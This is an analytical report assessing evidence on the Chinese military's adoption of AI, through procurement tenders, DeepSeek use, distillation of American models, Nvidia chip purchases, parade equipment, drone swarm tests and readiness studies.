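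The requests for deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) were less ambiguous. One RFP described a system that would gather video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages and store them in a searchable "fake sample library". Users could swap faces in a video or generate new scenes with sound. Another RFP was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also wanted to detect fakes, and one request specified four detection models and three sets of test data.

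Many requests concerned the security of the PLA's bases. One listed more than 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. Others called for cameras that recognize people in masks, software that tracks at least 350 vehicles at once, and storage for five million faces. A few covered phones and online accounts. One of these was for a tool that would recover deleted data and search payment records for signs of gambling, which could make a soldier vulnerable to blackmail. It was often unclear whether the PLA meant to monitor its own personnel or civilians.

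These security systems are less dramatic than swarms or submarine detection but probably the easiest for the PLA to get. Chinese companies already lead in facial recognition, and gate cameras operate with good light, a nearby power supply and no jamming. If the RFPs led to widespread use anywhere, base security is a likely area.

### From request to capability

An RFP can also be evidence that the PLA lacks something. A unit that asks for better submarine recognition in 2024 probably lacked satisfactory software in 2023. If it asks again a year later, the RFPs alone don't show whether the first product failed or worked so well that the unit wants more.

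The two CSET collections for 2023 and 2024 don't show what share of requests led to a contract, because neither study follows individual requests through to an award. The collections contain more than 9,000 RFPs and 2,857 awards, but the ratio of about a third is not a reliable estimate of that share. The RFP collection includes notices of intent and requests for quotations, so several entries may concern the same purchase. Some awards may never be made public, and the award collection is missing some from the early months of 2023.

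CSET's total of 9,000 PLA requests for proposals (RFPs) covers anything that "may involve" AI, so it includes some cyber and communications requests that seldom mentioned AI. CSET avoids some of this difficulty by not breaking the total down by technique or task, but as a result readers can't tell whether a "notable number" of maritime requests is 50 or 500.

Public tenders also leave out the most important military systems. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and a missile with an AI seeker would almost certainly not appear in an open tender. The PLA could therefore appear from these records to be focused on cameras and data processing while it pursues more ambitious work elsewhere, and the hidden contracts could be worth far more than the public ones.

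CSET released the raw contract data for the 2021 study on GitHub. The RFPs are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual ones because of their sensitivity, but invite readers to contact them with questions about sources. Another team could apply the same method to new tenders, but it could not easily find out whether the request to control 80 aircraft, for example, was for a working system or a simulation.

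### Do short deadlines mean fast adoption?

Many of the RFPs had small budgets and gave suppliers only three to six months from signing the contract to finish the project. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many ideas and wants to learn quickly which ones work. They suggest this approach could speed up adoption, and use it to argue that the Pentagon should buy faster.

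They are probably right about the experiments. If a unit spends a little on each of ten prototypes, it can afford for most to fail, and one good result may justify a larger contract. This approach suits software, which developers can change every few weeks.

Some of the short deadlines may mean only that the job is small or the product already exists. Cameras, number-plate readers and fingerprint scanners are on the market, and a competent supplier can install them in three months. A university can finish a small study of an algorithm in the same time.

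The deadlines also cover only the time between contract and delivery, leaving out the months a unit may spend getting approval and money beforehand and the trials, training and repairs that follow. A ship-recognition program could arrive after four months and then spend two years in testing. A deadline is also only the delivery date the buyer requests, and none of the three studies reports how often suppliers met theirs. Showing that the PLA adopts AI faster than the American military would require actual delivery and fielding dates for similar products on both sides.

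However, a common rule excludes firms less than three years old, which protects buyers from suppliers that might collapse halfway through a project. Probasco and colleagues note that the rule isn't universal, citing requests for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. Those requests don't quite prove the point, because an older company could win the contract and install DeepSeek's model.

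### Why the counts do not give a growth rate

The 2021 study found 343 AI contracts in eight months, or about 43 a month. The 2025 study found 2,857 in 24 months, or about 119 a month. The second rate is nearly three times the first, but the PLA's purchases of AI may not have grown that much.

The result depends heavily on which 2020 purchases one counts. CSET later compared American and Chinese military purchases over the same eight months and counted 119 Chinese AI contracts and 300 American ones. The Chinese figure is lower than the earlier count of 343, probably mostly because the comparison covered a narrower set of buyers and purchases.

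| What counts for 2020 | AI contracts | Per month | Apparent increase by 2023–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All AI contracts in the 2021 study | 343 | 43 | 2.8 times |
| Only those from PLA service branches | 188 | 24 | 5.1 times |
| CSET's later comparison with the United States | 119 | 15 | 8 times |

None of these increases is a real growth rate, because the studies used different methods. Fedasiuk and colleagues used 14 keywords and removed a third of the matches by hand. McFaul and colleagues used hundreds of keywords and counted data processing and specialized chips. State-owned firms did much of the buying in the 2020 records but only a little of it in the later ones. The pandemic also disrupted supply chains in 2020, and CSET warned that purchases from that year may not be typical.

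The AI share of all contracts would be more useful than a raw count of AI contracts because it would account for changes in how much the PLA publishes. Fedasiuk and colleagues could calculate this share because they knew the total number of public awards. McFaul and colleagues say only that AI notices were a small fraction of the total.

The choice of keywords alone can greatly change how many AI tenders a search finds. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the commercial data provider Datenna, drew on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records going back to 2020. A search for two Chinese words, roughly "smart" and "intelligence", found 1,617 tenders. Probasco and colleagues found more than five times as many in two years of records.

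The same caution applies to changes in what the PLA buys and from whom. Private companies made up 61% of known suppliers in 2020, and nontraditional vendors made up 72% of repeat winners in 2023 and 2024. But the 2020 figure includes companies that won only once, and the two studies defined private ownership differently. Command and control accounted for only 4% of the 2020 contracts, while decision support is common in the later requests for proposals. That could reflect a real shift, but Probasco and colleagues deliberately selected requests related to command and targeting.

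The best evidence of growth comes from the 2025 study, which used the same method for both years. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 AI award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although the study gives it as 16%. The disclosed value rose by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. These figures suggest steady growth in public AI contracts, but part of the increase could come from units publishing more of their contracts, or from suppliers and buyers adding "intelligent" to the names of products the military would have bought anyway.

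## Language models and American chips in military tenders and research papers

DeepSeek is a better measure of speed than the contract counts because its release dates are public. The company released its V3 language model in December 2024 and R1, a version that reasons step by step, in January 2025. Recorded Future found the first PLA or defence-industry procurement document that mentioned DeepSeek in February 2025. By late May it had found more than 150 mentions, although it counted some documents more than once.

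The PLA was slower to take up the first chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but most references to generative AI that Recorded Future found in the same kinds of records date from late 2023 onward. The gap was about a year, compared with a few weeks for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek was easier to adopt because its models are "open-weight", meaning the company publishes the numbers a model has learned in training. A military unit can download them and run the model on a network with no internet connection, without a contract or permission from DeepSeek. The choice was also politically safe. DeepSeek's founder met Xi at a symposium in February 2025, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 study by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group.

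Before DeepSeek, PLA researchers often worked with American models. In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities published a study of a model for intelligence work that they had built from Meta's open model Llama 13B. In August 2024, a state-owned shipbuilding institute requested tools that would work with an "OpenAI interface". Recorded Future sees this as a sign that the institute wanted OpenAI's technology, but the institute may have meant only the format that software uses to exchange data with OpenAI's models. Many Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have copied that format.

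### What units asked for

Many of the public examples come from two American sources. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) described several RFPs and announced a fuller CSET study of the PLA's language-model purchases. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report with more examples. Their inquiry was mainly about American companies that build products on Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the military records in the report.

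| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Use on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training range in Anhui Province | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, key facts, questions and answers, document drafting, flight paths, image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
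| Not given | DeepSeek | Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | DeepSeek | "Psychological attack" and propaganda | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for developing a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on a network without internet access | IANS |
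| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Drafting and checking medical records, help with clinical decisions | IANS |

Every row in the table is a request, and the May 2026 notice was only a request for comments. IANS also reports a July 10 notice for a cyber range, a closed network on which staff practise attacking and defending computers. It includes the same phrases as the Anhui notice, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so the two may belong to one project.

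Some of the requests are much harder to meet than others. Language models already translate and summarize well, and an analyst can check the result against the original. Controlling a group of unmanned vehicles is harder. A language model could turn an order such as "search the harbour" into a task for each vehicle, but it can take seconds to answer and sometimes makes things up, so ordinary control software would still have to steer the vehicles and keep them apart. A supplier could meet such a request with anything from a chat window added to an existing program to a system that plans the whole mission.

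The range of models has also grown. In an October 2025 report in BusinessWorld, Reuters said it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that involved DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. By May 2026 a single project named four model families. PLA buyers may now see the models as interchangeable, which would let them switch to a better one soon after its release.

### Contracts, trials and use

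The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of PLA procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for DeepSeek-based tools. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells servers with Huawei chips. Its defence contracts were all for hardware, and a server that can run DeepSeek can also run a lot of other software.

Jamestown reports that some pilot projects have begun and that PLA experts disagree about the results. Supporters at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology say DeepSeek used about 40% less energy in training than models like GPT-4. Critics describe uneven response times, tests too small to be reliable, and a tendency to assign targets too aggressively.

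Some of the technical claims are doubtful. Three researchers wrote that DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and the full DeepSeek models of early 2025 have 671 billion parameters (learned numbers), far too many for a small drone's computer. Much smaller versions might fit. Jamestown describes V3 as more compact than R1, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size.

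Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, so either the human team in this comparison is very large or the assessments are shallow.

The best evidence of delivery comes from TRS, a Chinese data company. Recorded Future found that TRS's annual report for 2024 lists the PLA's National Defense University and NUDT among the customers for its model for analysing public information. TRS says it began basing its products on a DeepSeek model in April 2024. If that date is right, some PLA users may have had a DeepSeek-based tool before any known tender named DeepSeek. Recorded Future thinks the PLA probably uses DeepSeek for intelligence work, but the evidence is a supplier's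 own account, and the two named customers are universities.

There is also some evidence that the defence industry uses DeepSeek. A senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop two Chinese fighter jets, said in 2025 that his team was using it in research. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a self-driving combat-support vehicle "powered by DeepSeek". DeepSeek's R1 model had been out for only a month, so DeepSeek may well have only a modest role in the vehicle, such as interpreting spoken orders.

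The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, according to IANS. They reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed, so the visits are evidence of contact, but not of a request, a trial or a system in use.

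### Training on the output of American models

PLA researchers have also used American models to build their own. In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a smaller "student" model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but doing it with another company's model without permission is disputed.

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The most detailed example in the full text, available on the news site MyJoyOnline, is from PLA Unit 96941. Its researchers wanted software to summarize computer code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of code, then trained a domestic model on those summaries and designed it to run entirely inside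 military networks.

Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, adds that the researchers found no significant difference in quality between the two models' summaries. The experiment succeeded, but neither Cheung nor Reuters gives evidence that other units adopted the result. Reuters describes 96941, the unit that did the work, as a cyber and intelligence unit, while Cheung infers from the number that it may belong to the Rocket Force.

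The other examples are experiments too. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for software that sorts social media posts. A team at the Academy of Military Science ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. That is closer to a military trial, but Reuters does not name an American model that it was distilled from. The figure of more than 80 covers distillation research in general, so the number of systems trained on American output is probably smaller.

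Papers usually appear one to two years after the work, so Cheung thinks they describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024 and show the minimum of what China can do now. That is a fair assumption about technical skill, but dependence on American companies may have fallen since then, because Chinese open-weight models have improved so much that a PLA laboratory can now download a strong Chinese teacher model.

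Those Chinese models may have been trained partly on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. Cheung cites a test in which Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest distillation, but a model can also pick up such phrases from chatbot conversations on the public web. A later Reuters review of more than 300 documents, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found that Chinese organizations were using output from American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. China rejects the American accusations, and the developer Moonshot denies that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

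### American chips in the records

The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers prefer. In autumn 2022 the US government stopped it from selling its A100 chip and the newer, faster H100 to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers reduced versions, the A800 and H800, until new rules covered those too in October 2023.

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name AI chips by model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These counts may overlap because a single record can name more than one chip.

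Not all 322 records are evidence of a breach of the export controls. The A100 went on sale in 2020, so some of its 177 records may date from before the ban. The 58 H100 records are stronger evidence, because that chip reached customers only at about the time the ban began. The records also include failed tenders. WireScreen's headline refers to "acquiring" chips, while The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes attempts to buy them, which is the safer reading of most of the records. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so the study also advertises its product.

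The largest purchase to reach the contract stage was a computing cluster of 474 nodes (linked computers), which NUDT ordered for about $55 million, or $116,000 per node. If each node held eight AI chips, a common design, the cluster would have about 3,800 chips. But WireScreen did not specify in its announcement which chips the cluster uses, and some clusters rely mostly on ordinary processors.

In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) concludes that the controls caused shortages and added costs but did not cut off the supply. Military buyers increasingly went through commercial intermediaries or rented computing time instead of buying hardware. WireScreen does not allege that Nvidia knew about the transactions.

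McFaul and Bresnick report finding hundreds of RFPs for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using DeepSeek and Qwen. In July 2024, a unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide A100s or an older Nvidia chip. If that means ordinary processor cores, the amount of computing time was modest, equivalent to about 1,140 cores running for a year, or perhaps ten to twenty modern servers.

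Reuters also found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which academics at NUDT and the "Seven Sons" universities mentioned A100s, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. An application that mentions an A100 shows that the researchers used one, or at least designed their method for one, but not when they got it. They may have bought it legally before the ban.

### Nvidia's reply

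Nvidia has played down concerns about the Chinese military's use of its chips. Its spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters in 2025, before the WireScreen study, that "recycling small quantities of old, second-hand products doesn't enable anything new". Rizzo said that using restricted chips for military purposes would be a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance, and that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military needs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns.

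Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling to China, but parts of its case are plausible. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA documents require domestic technology. Jamestown told Reuters that more contractors in 2025 claimed to use only Chinese hardware, though Reuters could not confirm the trend. Huang's claim about security doesn't fit the records well, since PLA units kept asking for Nvidia products by name. The units may use these products only for research and not in weapons, where a hidden flaw or a lack of spare parts would matter more.

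Nobody outside China can tell from these records how many American chips the PLA uses. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot assess the scale of that use from theirs. Each tender counts as one record, whether it is for one server or a hundred.

### Running a model and training one

The number of chips the PLA needs depends heavily on whether it trains large models or only runs them. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token (a short piece of text). Training repeats that calculation and then works backwards through the model to correct its errors. The backward step takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of roughly six for each token of training text.

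For a model with N parameters and T tokens of training text, the comparison with a user who processes D tokens a day is:

training ÷ one day of use ≈ 6NT ÷ 2ND = 3T ÷ D

A headquarters that processed 10 million tokens a day with a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 4.5 million days, or more than 12,000 years, to use as much computing power as the training did.

Running a model requires enough chips to hold all of it in memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, so two are just enough. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s named a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek. Sixteen chips could hold up to eight copies of that model, or let researchers adapt it to their own data. By contrast, DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for about two months to train V3.

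Heavy use would narrow the gap. If a million people each processed 100,000 tokens a day, which is easy with AI agents that work through long tasks, after about 15 months they would have used as much computation as training did.

### Do chips limit the PLA?

Running a language model takes fewer chips than training one. A few dozen are enough to give a headquarters a capable model, so "small quantities" can matter, which weakens one part of Nvidia's argument. Another part is stronger, because Huawei can probably supply that many chips. Jamestown found PLA researchers who praised DeepSeek for running on weaker Chinese processors, so export controls are unlikely to stop the PLA from using the models it already has.

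The argument for controls is stronger when applied to the civilian companies that train the models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial laboratories build China's most capable models, many of them trained on American-designed chips, and that the PLA then deploys these models. Slowing the laboratories would therefore slow the PLA too. Probasco and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the RFPs of 2023 and 2024. In this view, the most important chips are ones the PLA never buys, so WireScreen's counts of military purchases are of little relevance.

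However, the controls have not kept Chinese models far behind American ones. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as the American model Mythos Preview. The committee notes that Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The PLA can download Zhipu's model like anyone else, and later export rules cannot remove it from circulation.

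Chips may still hold back the PLA's own research. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at NUDT, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI work "to some degree". Specialized military models also need training, often on secret data that civilian companies can't see. The PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering, for example, said in a 2025 patent filing that it had used A100s to train a system for detecting targets in images taken from above. Training a model like that takes far fewer chips than training DeepSeek did, so domestic supplies may be enough for it as well.

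The evidence suggests that chips limit the quality of the next Chinese models more than they limit how widely the PLA can use current ones. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a route for Nvidia to sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. If Chinese laboratories train better open-weight models on H200s, the PLA will benefit even if it never buys the chips itself.

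## AI in equipment, exercises and parades

China displays some of its newest military equipment at parades and on state television. A drone filmed in flight is closer to actual use than one described in a tender. But the footage doesn't show the drone's software, so outsiders usually have to rely on the filmmakers' description of it.

The Chinese state controls much of what outside observers see. Rules from February 2025 ban people from posting military information online that the PLA has not disclosed. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) notes that the ban covers weapons tests, drills, deployments and units' combat capabilities. Bystanders who film a failure, such as a drone crash, now have good reason not to post it, while the national news may still report successful tests.

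### The September 2025 parade

On September 3, 2025, the PLA paraded groups of uncrewed land, sea and air equipment through Beijing. According to the official account, CGTN's *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025), the ground vehicles can scout, carry out assaults and clear mines. It also reports that soldiers can operate the vehicles remotely, and that the vehicles can "move independently" and work in groups. The underwater vessels can supposedly identify targets on their own and attack together. ECNS, another state outlet, used the term "AI-powered" in its headline, *China's V-Day parade showcases unmanned, AI-powered military gear* (2025).

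Spectators could see none of these abilities, because the submarines were moved through the city over land and the vehicles kept to a rehearsed route. The parade does suggest that the hardware exists. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research organization, listed large uncrewed underwater vessels and an uncrewed helicopter among the equipment shown for the first time. CSIS's *China's Military Display and Its Indo-Pacific Message* also notes that none of China's new equipment has been tested in war. Some of the machines had support roles, such as evacuation and carrying ammunition, according to The Standard's *Show of might as China displays weapons in military parade* (2025).

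"Robot wolves", four-legged machines weighing about 70 kilograms, attracted much attention abroad. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that the state broadcaster CCTV had described them as an upgrade from earlier robot dogs and said they would replace soldiers in life-threatening situations. A legged robot needs sophisticated software to keep its balance on rough ground, but that software doesn't choose where to go or what to shoot. When CCTV showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, a soldier was steering it by remote control.

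The PLA is also working on uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed fighters. An air force anniversary film from November 2025 showed a GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing drone, in formation with two crewed jets. Viewers could not tell from the film whether the drone was making any decisions. An ordinary autopilot can hold a fixed distance from a lead aircraft that broadcasts its position, and a controller on the ground could also have been flying the drone.

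### The frigate Qinzhou

The Qinzhou, a guided-missile frigate of about 5,000 tons, is a better-documented case. In April 2026, Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* reported that the Chinese navy was adding an AI algorithm to the ship to deal with blind spots in air defence.

Military Times took the claim from an official military website, which cited state media. Global Times' *Chinese official media reveals new details on Type 054B frigate* (2026) attributed "near-zero blind spots" to "advanced AI algorithms" and cited an earlier official report, a short item from CCTV's military channel that the Chinese site Huanqiu published on March 29. The Chinese text doesn't mention AI. It says the ship's new architecture provides more computing power, and that stronger algorithms will shrink or even eliminate the blind spots, allowing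 better use of "a certain type of weapon".

The mention of AI therefore seems to have first appeared in the English version. Global Times may have had more information, perhaps from the experts it quoted, but journalists also often treat "algorithm" and "AI" as the same thing. Majumdar's *China reveals enhanced sensors, ASW role for Type 054B frigate* also mentions AI tools, but it relies on Global Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

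A warship can have blind spots because its own mast blocks a radar or because a missile flies so low that its echo gets lost among the waves. Software can help by combining the readings of several sensors and passing a target from one weapon to the next. Engineers have done this with conventional mathematics for decades, so the "stronger algorithms" could be a neural network or just a faster version of an old method.

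The Qinzhou joined the navy in May 2025 and has trained with destroyers and amphibious ships, according to Majumdar. Seawaves' *PLA Navy's second Type 054B frigate commissioned* describes CCTV footage of the ship firing its main gun and its 11-barrelled close-defence gun, but the footage doesn't show which software picked the target. Rahmat (2026), in *Japan reports first detection of Type 054B frigate*, reported that Japan saw a sister ship heading for the Western Pacific in May 2026. If the algorithm is part of the standard combat system, the PLA has fielded it, whether or not it counts as AI.

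### One operator, 200 drones

On January 20, 2026, CCTV described a test by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #14* (2026). DroneXL (2026) adds that the drones were fixed-wing aircraft and that the researchers developed the swarm's algorithm with simulators and live flights. NUDT researcher Xiang Xiaojia said the drones had an anti-jamming algorithm and could plan their own paths when an enemy jammed them.

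Two months later, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation made a similar claim about a smaller swarm, saying one person could control 96 drones. EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) described a precision strike test. FPRI's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) recounts that the company's engineers told state television the drones could finish a mission together "even with zero signal". FPRI thinks similar claims from Chinese civilian companies make this one somewhat more credible. Those claims add only a little support, since they also come from developers.

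A high number of drones per operator is weak evidence of advanced AI. An operator who gave each of 200 drones ten seconds of attention would need more than half an hour to attend to them all, so software must be flying them. But that software can be very simple. In a drone light show, one small crew launches thousands of drones, and each follows a route that a computer worked out beforehand.

"Zero signal" is also ambiguous. If the drones lose contact with the operator but can still talk to one another, they can divide the work among themselves, which would be impressive. If they can't communicate at all, they have to rely on their own sensors or a plan made before take-off. A swarm on preset routes could also complete its mission with zero signal, as long as nothing unexpected happened.

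Both demonstrations fit the demand in earlier tenders for control of many aircraft at once. But they were trials by developers, and neither is evidence that an ordinary unit has a swarm.

### Why footage says little about autonomy

Video of a drone flying to a building and striking it may not show whether a pilot steered the drone by radio, the drone followed stored coordinates, or its own computer found the building and chose the approach.

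The differences appear when something goes wrong:

| Event | Remote control | Preset route | Onboard decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An enemy jams the link to the operator | The drone circles, goes home or crashes | It continues as planned | It continues and can still adjust |
| The target moves after launch | The operator redirects the drone | The drone goes to the old position | It searches for the target and follows it |
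| Several drones crash | The operator reassigns their tasks | Their tasks remain undone | The other drones take over |

A drone that keeps flying under jamming may be on a preset route, and one that changes its task may have received an order from someone off camera, so neither behavior alone is enough to show autonomy. If testers jam the link, then move the target to a place the developers did not know about, and the drones still find it, onboard software is the likely explanation. That software may still not be modern AI, because heat-seeking missiles have tracked moving aircraft without it since the 1950s.

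Chinese television could show such a test, but viewers would have to trust that the jamming was real and that the target's new position was a surprise. Foreign ships and aircraft near an exercise could learn more by recording radio signals. Those recordings could show the drones changing course together while no one was sending them commands, which would be hard to fake. Any such recordings are probably secret.

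For most of the public cases, the stage of the vehicle is much clearer than the stage of its AI.

| Case | What viewers saw | Stage of the hardware | Stage of the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parade vehicles and submarines | Equipment on a fixed route | Delivery, perhaps fielding | Unknown |
| Robot dogs and wolves | Walking machines, in one exercise under remote control | Trial | Little sign of any beyond balance and movement |
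| Drones that accompany fighters | Formation flight | Trial | Unknown |
| Qinzhou | A ship sailing and firing | Routine use | Probably fielded with the ship, but may not be AI |
| Swarms | Many drones flying together | Trial | Trial, on the developers' word |

### The CSIS study of readiness

In November 2026, CSIS published *Peace Disease*, a study of how well the PLA would fight with the equipment it has. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) thought the best sources were foreigners with direct experience of the PLA. They interviewed military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had encountered its forces at sea, in the air or on land, and combined their accounts with Chinese and foreign documents.

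This method is useful because it doesn't depend on what the PLA chooses to publish. A foreign pilot can see how a Chinese pilot reacts to an unexpected turn but can't see the software in a Chinese command post, so the interviews are much better evidence about people than about AI. Most of the interviewees wanted to stay anonymous, and they serve governments that are wary of China. The study also deliberately looked for weaknesses, to balance all the writing on Chinese strengths, and is not an overall assessment. Jones and colleagues say that China has improved almost across the board.

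They found that the PLA's newer standing joint commands should help the services fight together, but that habits and culture change more slowly than formal structure. A military commander and a political commissar share authority in PLA units, which could cause confusion or delay in combat. The purges have also removed many operational commanders. According to War on the Rocks, a Pentagon report similarly concluded that the services would struggle to coordinate strikes and assess the damage quickly enough.

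Training fared poorly in the study. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026), Fortune's account of the study, describes exercises that are often scripted, predictable or too easy. Chinese studies have called heavily scripted pilot training "nanny-style", and a single mistake can end a career. Jones and colleagues also list falsified training certificates and fabricated maintenance books among the effects of corruption. Lim worried that records of this sort would mislead decision-support systems.

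Two of the study's six areas of weakness are closely related to AI, though AI itself is not one of them, and the study notes that China is putting significant resources into it. One is submarine warfare, an "Achilles' heel" for the navy, which is consistent with the many tenders for software to recognize submarines by sound. The other is dynamic targeting, which is finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody had planned for. Observers told the researchers that the Chinese air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones.

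Faster targeting is the benefit promised in the journal articles on the kill chain. If the PLA already had good targeting software in routine use, its air force should be better at hitting moving targets than the finding indicates. This is some evidence that the PLA doesn't have such software in routine use, but not strong evidence. The software may exist only in a few units that foreigners rarely encounter, or it may work well but officers still have to wait for permission to fire.

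### Does the PLA need combat experience?

Ma notes that China's air force played a minimal role in the 1979 war with Vietnam and last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967. In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, Heath (2025) accepts that the PLA has impressive weapons but considers its ability to turn them into combat power far from proven. Chinese forces often inflict severe losses in American wargames about Taiwan, but the designers have to assume how well each side would use its equipment.

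Lack of combat experience could slow the useful adoption of AI in particular. In a war, soldiers soon discover which tools fail, and they have every reason to complain. In a scripted exercise, the planners know where the enemy will be, so a target-recognition program can pass without being tested against decoys. If a mistake can end a career, an officer may also leave an unreliable new tool out of the exercise, or use it and falsely report that it worked, so its developers don't learn about the fault.

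Writers in Chinese journals often complain that the PLA lacks combat data. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Military Times that American forces have built up far more of it over decades of operations abroad. Bresnick argues that PLA leaders want decision-support software to make up for inexperience. If so, they most want AI for the task on which they have the least data to train and check it.

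The usual reply is that other things, such as better exercises, can partly replace combat. T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), from the US Army's training command, describes "high-intensity realistic training" against units that specialize in playing the enemy. As a small example, Chinese television showed a navy unit in January 2026 defending itself against several waves of attack drones flying very low. The T2COM report and the CSIS study can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the best training centres can be demanding while many ordinary units still follow a script. The US Army also has a reason to take its main rival seriously, since it has to prepare soldiers for the worst.

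Simulation is cheaper than exercises, and a computer can repeat a battle thousands of times. NBR expects the PLA to use AI-enabled simulation to train forces that have never fought and to produce data for an eventual "command brain". The risk is that the forces and the software both learn from the same assumptions. If the designers wrongly assume that Taiwan's air defences will collapse on the first day, officers will expect a collapse and the software will predict one, and their agreement will seem to confirm the assumption.

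The PLA also studies other countries' wars closely. In *Learning Without Bleeding*, Lee and Bondar (2026) trace how quickly Chinese analysts spot new ideas in the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, and how the PLA turns them into training, purchases and new units. In *Research on Integrated Defense Against Precision Strikes by the Powerful Enemy*, three air force authors, Zhang, Sun and Hu (2026), look for patterns in more than a dozen conflicts led by the United States. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) reports a rise in PLA commentary on American use of AI in war. The Australian analyst Malcolm Davis told Military Times that there is no reason the PLA won't learn from how the United States and Israel have used AI to plan strikes on Iran.

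Outsiders can learn a lot about drone designs, tactics and jamming from the war in Ukraine, because both sides film them constantly. They can learn less about software. A Chinese analyst can read that American planners used an AI tool, but probably not how often it was wrong or which features the planners stopped using. China would also need the underlying data, which armies rarely share with rivals.

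American combat experience also has limits. Ma notes that the United States has recently fought insurgents and smaller powers such as Iraq and Iran, not another major power. A model trained on those wars could do badly against China. Practice at finding and fixing faults under pressure may be the more lasting American advantage.

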